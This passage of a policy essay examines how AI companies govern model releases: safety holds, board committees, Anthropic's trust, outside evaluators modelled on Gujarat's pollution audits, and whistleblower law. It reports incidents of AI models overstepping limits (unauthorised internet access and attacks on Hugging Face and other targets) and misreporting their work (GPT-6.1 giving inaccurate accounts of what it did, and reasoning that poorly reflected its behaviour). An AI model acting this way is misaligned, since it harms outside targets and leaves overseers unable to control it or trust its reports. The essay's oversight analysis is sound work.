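Under the third rule, only a committee of three outside directors may lift the hold. Management applies to them on 3 June. They meet on 5 June, hear from the head of safety without the chief executive in the room, and refuse to act until both tests are complete. The rival launches on 11 June. The biology sessions end on 19 June without finding anything alarming, the committee lifts the hold, and the company launches on Monday 22 June. The record contains both test reports, management's estimate of the lost sales and this note:

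> On 5 June, the committee voted three to none to maintain the hold. It did not consider a rival's launch a reason to release before the biology result. The hold was lifted on 19 June after both tests passed.

The outcome under any of these rules could be different with other people in charge. A cautious chief executive might wait until 19 June under the first rule, and three directors who owe their seats to the chief executive might lift the hold in an afternoon under the third. The choice of rule reliably changes what happens if nobody acts and who has to explain themselves.

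In this example, the committee's extra wait turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody could have known that on 10 June. Suppose that launching 12 days later cost the company $60 million, and that a dangerous model would have done $2 billion of harm. Waiting was worth it if the chance that the last 18 sessions would reveal such a danger, and that the biology filter would have failed to contain it, was above

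$60 million ÷ $2,000 million = 3%

But people outside the company would bear most of the $2 billion, while the company would lose all of the $60 million. A committee will do this calculation differently from the chief executive only if its members have a duty to count the harm to outsiders, or choose to.

### OpenAI from May to September 2026

OpenAI twice chose to continue evaluating the models that later attacked Hugging Face, despite warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed models in training communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call traced the alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and decided the evaluation did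 not need to stop. The models' activity then crashed an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems the following weekend. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

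None of these was a decision to release anything, so a rule that applied only to launches would have made no difference. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it. The rule on restarting is easy to forget, but on 7 July the company had already stopped and made repairs, and its mistake was to start again before anyone understood what the models had been doing.

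After OpenAI discovered the attack, it immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

Astra had no part in the attack, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The tests were still under way, but the company acted without waiting for proof. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described this as possibly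 the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the government voluntarily.

OpenAI wrote that the hold brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company was also trying to sell its models to businesses for defence against hackers, which Fortune (2026) reported it saw as a critical source of revenue, and Astra was much better at such defence than its predecessor. Rivals did not stop, and Anthropic's position, according to Axios, was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

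OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and published some of the test results behind its decision to release the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with the normal safeguards off, Sol targeted systems outside its task in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

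OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company automatically monitored every use of the model with tools and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning, which the monitors read, was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than Sol's had been.

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, including against targets the model had described as real. Astra had carried out none in OpenAI's own simulation. The tests differed, so both results may be accurate, but anyone who read only OpenAI's results before the release would have expected a better-behaved model than the institute found.

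On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to do harder tasks with less human help. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done.

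### What the cancellation is evidence for

Since July, Jain's team had reported to an executive who also ran research. OpenAI cancelled a flagship model in the team's third month under this arrangement, at an awkward moment for the company, even though such an arrangement should make a cancellation less likely. The merger did not end serious safety holds, at least in the short run.

But OpenAI could have decided otherwise. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI says its leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations". Stanciuc attributes the cancellation to the company without naming who decided, so it isn't clear whether Jain's team stopped the release or persuaded someone else to.

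The circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI's models had attacked another company two months earlier, and the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident. Customers would also notice the faults in GPT-6.1, since few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A harder test would be a model that customers love, with a danger they can't see, in a year without a scandal. OpenAI did release the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which came close to that description.

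Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* in the newsletter Transformer, credited OpenAI for the cancellation but argued that no private company should make such decisions. A company earns more by having the best model, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a competitor that is behind has a strong incentive to ignore the same warning signs. Jackson wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

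Jackson pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so publicizing the danger would have been a strange way to court them. This is a reason to doubt some people's likely objection that OpenAI was only seeking attention for an impressively dangerous product.

Jackson's argument about incentives is convincing, but companies still need an internal rule. Drug manufacturers need FDA approval, and the law still requires them to have a quality unit, because the FDA sees only a small part of what happens in a factory. Government approval of releases also would not have covered the June evaluation, which took place inside the company. In August, the US government was still working out how it would review models before release, including basic questions such as how long a review would take.

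### Who can overrule OpenAI's management

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024 and made up of part-time directors, can stop a release against management's wishes. OpenAI (2025) told a summit in Paris that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original nonprofit kept control of the new company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

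The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee within the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model meets every limit in the company's own framework. When directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the example of the three rules, these directors could not give the $60 million any weight in itself, but they could consider whether a delay would hurt the mission.

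The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. He therefore does not rely only on what management chooses to show the committee.

The committee has used some of this authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit, that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. He described requests, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if management refused one. He also didn't say which models the committee delayed or for how long. The committee has never publicly ordered a halt that management opposed.

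Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring but reviewed OpenAI's compliance term by term. It found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. OpenAI had not published the contract that contains the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI was supposed to have a second director serving only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, but in September it had not yet named one.

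They also could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. If nobody had, its approval right was useless in the weeks before the attack, when it could have done the most good. A company can avoid this by requiring staff to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever a model leaves its test environment, even if it seems unimportant.

Below the committee, OpenAI relies on the Safety Advisory Group. Its leaders serve one-year terms, an arrangement the company said would combine experience with fresh perspectives, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation makes it harder for one person to grow too comfortable with the developers. But a leader may want her next job from an executive whose launch she is reviewing.

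The attorneys general can enforce the terms in court. They cannot approve or reject a model, but they must receive notice before any material change to the committee's authority, so it is harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly than to rewrite its own safety framework. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor the company every quarter, and said, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit." Not For Private Gain's review in September did not mention one. A court case would take months, so it is more useful for protecting the committee's powers than for deciding a particular launch.

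### Anthropic after its share offering

Anthropic gives outsiders power over its directors rather than its releases. When approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust isn't required, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on the risk reports. If both must agree, the officer can block a report, but still works for the company the chief executive runs.

The Trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, says the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" directors who make up a majority of the authorised seats. If the Trust thought management was releasing dangerous models, it could therefore elect directors who would replace the chief executive.

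Directors chosen by the Trust first made up a majority of the board in April 2026, Kingston noted in a forum comment. But a vacancy can remove that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October as having seven seats, four of which belonged to the Trust, with one of those four vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

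According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic went public in November and expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. The registration statement gave a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. The new shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders to demand either faster or slower launches.

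Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The first point matters more for a release rule, because the Trust may be unable to block a launch that the founders and most employees want. They are also the people with the most to gain from a higher share price. However, many Anthropic employees took the job because they were worried about AI, so a chief executive could not count on their votes for a reckless release.

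The Trust is publicly known to have appointed directors, but not to have removed one or refused to approve a risk report. Replacing directors also takes far longer than the few days there usually are between a bad test result and a launch. The threat of replacing them could make a chief executive more careful over several years, but a committee that can stop the release directly would be more helpful to a head of safety who needs an answer within days.

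### When a veto backfires

A hard veto can make the person who has it less willing to use it. Suppose each hold costs the company $5 million a day and leads to an argument with the chief executive. If the head of safety can only approve a model or stop it completely, she will probably save her veto for cases where she is almost certain the model has a serious fault. A model with a one in ten chance of such a fault will be released, with her concerns noted in a few sentences of the report.

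The developers may change their behaviour too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him makes less effort to find things out. Developers who expect every fault to lead to a hold may stop looking for faults, or discuss them only in person, which would leave the company without the evidence that a veto depends on. They can also avoid the rule by calling a new model an "update" or a "research preview".

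Smaller holds reduce both problems. A tester with a vague worry needs a way to act on it without being certain.

| Hold | Who can place it | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day stop | Any tester | Stops the launch or run while testers check a result | After two working days, unless the head of safety extends it |
| Restricted release | Head of safety | Turns off one capability or limits the model to a few users | When the named test passes, or the chief executive overrides it in writing |
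| Full hold | Head of safety | Stops release, internal use or further training, as specified | When the model meets the conditions, or a board committee overrides it |

A two-day stop would have been a suitable response to the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave only a few testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, which resembles a restricted release. It also cancelled GPT-6.1, which was more drastic than a full hold.

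In the table, the chief executive can override the rule only for a restricted release, because the company can reverse most mistakes at that level. If a restricted release goes badly, she can withdraw the model the same day. A committee should make the decision if the possible harm is catastrophic or if the company can't take the model back, as when it publishes the weights. Sending every dispute to part-time directors would slow the company down, and the directors would soon start approving requests without reading them.

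Time limits keep holds from lasting indefinitely, but they can reward a product team for stalling. If a hold expires after ten days and the developers take eight to hand over the logs, the testers have two days left. The time limit should pause while testers wait for something they requested. The head of safety has to state at the start which result would end the hold, so developers know what to work on and she can't keep adding conditions. A committee should have to answer an appeal within five working days, and the hold should stand if the committee misses that deadline.

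Before the release, the person overriding the rule should state in writing, in their own words, the failed result, the limit it exceeded and the reason for going ahead. The committee and the head of safety should get a copy that day. At GSK, seven managers received Cheryl Eckard's memo about the Cidra plant, and none replied. A rule like this would have required one of them to answer her or stop the shipments.

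Company lawyers may dislike keeping a file of signed overrides, because an attorney general investigating an accident would ask for it first. They may advise executives to write as little as possible, so the rule should specify what an override must contain. An executive who is unwilling to sign a specific reason can let the hold stand. This may sometimes delay a safe product. The company should accept such delays for its most dangerous models, but probably not for minor interface changes.

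Staff should be free to withdraw a model, turn off a capability or go back to a version that has already passed the tests without approval, as long as they record what they did. If OpenAI had needed two weeks of testing before it could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update, the faulty model would have stayed in use for those two weeks. A fix that adds anything new still has to go through the tests.

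## Adding outside checks and protected ways to report

Apart from a few outside directors, everyone who applies a release rule works for the company. If the head of safety announces that a model passed its tests, a customer can't tell whether it did or whether she gave in to pressure. An outside evaluator is more credible because her salary, shares and next promotion don't depend on the launch. She may also have tested rival models, so she can tell whether a result is unusual. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which compared the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies, something no company's own staff could have done.

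But companies usually choose their outside evaluators, and an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to please the client. The best evidence of how much harm this conflict of interest can do, and of what helps, comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The rules included safeguards that people often propose for AI audits. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

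Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the system was largely corrupt anyway. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements. The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants. For particles in chimney gases, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the engineers' readings were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Even if the auditors had passed every plant that met the limit, fewer than half of their passes (41 out of 93) would have been correct.

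The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system at 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, chosen by lot, and left the other 240 as they were. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
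- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

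Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. With the top 1% of readings capped, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

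Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so they could not isolate the effect of random assignment, central payment or repeat readings. They have some separate evidence about the bonus, because auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began, but this evidence compares different years rather than randomly assigned groups. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated her readings, and an auditor whose readings are sometimes repeated still has a reason to be lenient if the plant decides whether to rehire her.

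The plants had good reason to care what the auditors wrote, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment.

### Terms for hiring an AI evaluator

An AI company could adopt much of this design, though it would need other companies or an outside body for some of it.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for an AI evaluator | Difficulty |
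|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body draws the evaluator from a list of qualified organisations | For some risks the list may have only two names |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Several companies pay into a fund in advance, and the fee is the same whatever the result | A company that dislikes the results can stop contributing |
| Unannounced repeat readings | A second evaluator repeats a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model | Both evaluators may use the same flawed test |
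| Pay for accuracy | A bonus when the second evaluator gets matching results | It works for measurements but not for opinions |

Having a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests deters frequent misreporting more than it deters a single false report. If the first evaluator misreports ten results, the chance that the second repeats at least one of those tests is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the first misreports only the one result that would have stopped the launch, the chance is 20%. The second evaluator should therefore always repeat the few tests that could block a launch, and choose among the rest at random.

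The bonus is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's engineers could compare a reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science is ready, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a colleague's overall verdict, they would soon learn to give the verdict everyone expected. The company should pay for accuracy only on questions of fact, such as how many of 200 attempts succeeded, and pay a flat fee for judgement.

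The contract also has to specify what the evaluator may see and publish. AI evaluators often have to negotiate both, whereas Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as the plant.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers of its own models. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, meaning models that act against the intentions of the people in charge of them. The review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

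METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

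Someone who read only the public report could have reached METR's conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because "not capable enough" is no longer reassuring once the company trains a more capable model.

Anthropic chose METR for this work. METR is a nonprofit and has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It doesn't seem to need the fees, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it does need access from Anthropic, which donors can't supply. An evaluator should also publish a list of its donors, because a donor with a large holding of Anthropic shares would create the same conflict of interest in a less visible form.

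Some critics consider METR too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

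METR's published work partly answers this. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic responded to months of such criticism by giving METR more access, which companies don't usually do with a reviewer they want to control. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can criticise a release but can't stop one, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

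The terms have improved since METR agreed to do the misalignment review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved in and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

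Anthropic used that right heavily the first time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This is plausible because the study was about how Anthropic builds models, but outsiders can't check it. The older terms, which included a veto, led to no redactions, probably because those reviewers saw much less that was worth hiding.

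METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Every evaluator should insist on a clause granting this right. A company could go further and let someone independent, such as a retired judge bound to secrecy, rule on any redaction the evaluator disputes.

One difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts became known. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion piece, *Review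 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A single estimate of 1.97 may simply be correct, even though it resembles the readings from Gujarat factories that always came in just under the limit. In Gujarat, hundreds of suspicious readings and a second set of measurements exposed the pattern. A company should publish the range along with the verdict. A range such as "between 1.6 and 2.3, probably just under 2" (the endpoints are invented) would have prepared readers for METR's conclusion.

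The arrangement gives METR strong access, but it falls short of the Gujarat design because Anthropic still picks its evaluator and no second organisation repeats METR's work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and could ask one of them to repeat some of the tests. It could also guarantee METR's access for two years, so that it couldn't withdraw that access over one harsh report.

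### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they have done so by following the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories have to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and providing assurance on these risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information. The code also encourages signatories to give risk staff incentives and enough independence to make unbiased assessments. It doesn't prescribe a reporting line, so placing safety under research, as OpenAI does, is not automatically a breach.

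The code also normally requires tests by qualified independent evaluators. A company can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is sensible while good evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more. The Act allowed the European Commission to start enforcing these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

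California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model release, the company must also disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing the model. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or an independent safety function, so a company with a weak arrangement can comply if its framework describes that arrangement honestly.

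The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in this group and far less for the largest. The law probably helps more by making it illegal for a company to break its own published framework. That makes a precise framework valuable to the safety team, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

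### Washington's voluntary system

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary requests to AI companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be.

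Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. Its source said the model had hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

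OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it probably didn't feel entirely voluntary, because Anthropic had recently cut off access to two of its own models over a Commerce Department directive. The episode shows that officials can slow a launch within days, much faster than a court could. But because the officials acted without a rule, the companies had no published standard to meet, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the restriction was too strict, too lenient or a favour to someone.

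In September, leading companies signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that they did, and Congress was still considering binding rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described a draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

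### Who the government's testers answer to

The US government's own testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices had made the GPT-5.6 request.

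Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. The testers would then be in much the same position as a safety team that reports to a head of research who wants to launch, because they would report to an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead. However, the White House was stricter over GPT-5.6 than OpenAI wanted, and testers may have more influence on such decisions if they work close to the people making them. Supporters also hope the move would bring CAISSI more money.

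ABC News put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt in publication is more worrying than the informal reporting line, because published reports would let outsiders notice if CAISSI's conclusions started to follow the administration's wishes.

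Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to launch their own safety standards body in late 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body would have the expertise that governments lack and could spread good tests quickly. It could also run the central fund and assign evaluators at random, as in Gujarat. But its standards would restrict its own members, and any of them could threaten to leave.

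The American nuclear industry has made a similar arrangement work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and its ratings affect what they pay for insurance. But the institute has the backing of a federal regulator that can shut a plant down, and the AI companies' new body would have no comparable backing.

### When employees may speak

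Outside evaluators only visit or check samples, so employees, who are there every day, may be the only people who know that someone changed a summary or ignored an alert. Companies have sometimes paid employees to keep quiet.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticizing the company or revealing that restriction, and that those who refused to sign could lose their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left because he doubted OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI announced that it would not take back anyone's vested shares. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where it bound both sides.

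That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so. Secret clauses are particularly harmful because outsiders can't tell whether a former employee is satisfied or has been silenced. Anyone assessing a company should ask for its current exit agreement and for written confirmation that it has released everyone who signed an older one.

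SB 53 made some of this protection law. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or breaches of the act. The employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof would help employees in cases where every event has an ordinary explanation.

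The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell their directors and officers about reports at least once a quarter, excluding any director or officer a report accuses.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, or a salesman who overhears that a model failed its tests. California's general whistleblower law does protect employees who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

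To qualify on the ground of danger, the danger must also be large. A tester needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, and the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The tester who found that a model had broken into a simulated hospital network in three of twelve attempts might not have enough evidence. But if the company's published framework promises not to release a model that fails this test, and the company is about to release it, she can report a breach of the framework without estimating the number of victims.

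Congress may provide wider protection through the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would cover employees and contractors nationwide who report security flaws, violations of the law or serious dangers to the public. They could complain to the Labor Department, sue if it was slow to act, and win back their jobs with double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights. The bill appears not to have become law. The EU's existing whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

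A company doesn't have to wait for any of this. It can open its reporting channel to every employee, contractor and outside evaluator, and send reports straight to the chair of the board's safety committee. It can also state in every contract that the contract doesn't prevent anyone from reporting to a public authority. These steps cost very little compared with a safety team's computing budget.

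### Why a large reward is unlikely

Protection from dismissal doesn't make up for a ruined career, so some laws also pay whistleblowers. Cheryl Eckard and Dinesh Thakur received their millions under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that cheated the federal government, on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the case in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower normally gets 15–25% of what the government recovers if the department takes over the case, and 25–30% if she pursues it alone.

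The Act applies only if a false claim involved government money. Public health programmes paid for GSK's and Ranbaxy's drugs, so prosecutors could treat bills for substandard drugs as false claims. Suppose an AI company sells a federal agency $40 million of access to a model under a contract that requires the model to pass certain security tests, and the company fakes the results. If a court counts the whole price as the loss, the company owes $120 million before penalties, and a whistleblower whose case the department takes over gets between $18 million and $30 million. If the company sells the model only to private customers, the whistleblower gets nothing under the Act, even if the model is dangerous.

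A government contract may not be enough either. The lie has to concern something that mattered to the government's decision to pay, which is hard to prove if the contract never mentions safety tests. The reward also depends on the contract's price. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, and a reward based on three times that amount won't persuade many people to risk their careers. An agency that wants to hear from AI company employees could write the safety tests into its contracts and make the company certify the results before each payment.

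The SEC also pays for tips, awarding 10–30% of the penalties it collects when they exceed $1 million. An employee could use this route if the company misled investors about a danger it knew of. That is easier to show for a listed company, as Anthropic has been since November, because it has to publish far more that an employee can compare with what she has seen. But the SEC protects investors, so she would have to show that the company deceived its shareholders, not only that the model was unsafe.

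## Testing whether independence is holding

A board that wants to know whether its safety function is still independent has to check for itself, because executives tend to be more optimistic than the staff who do the work.

### The gap between the chart and the job

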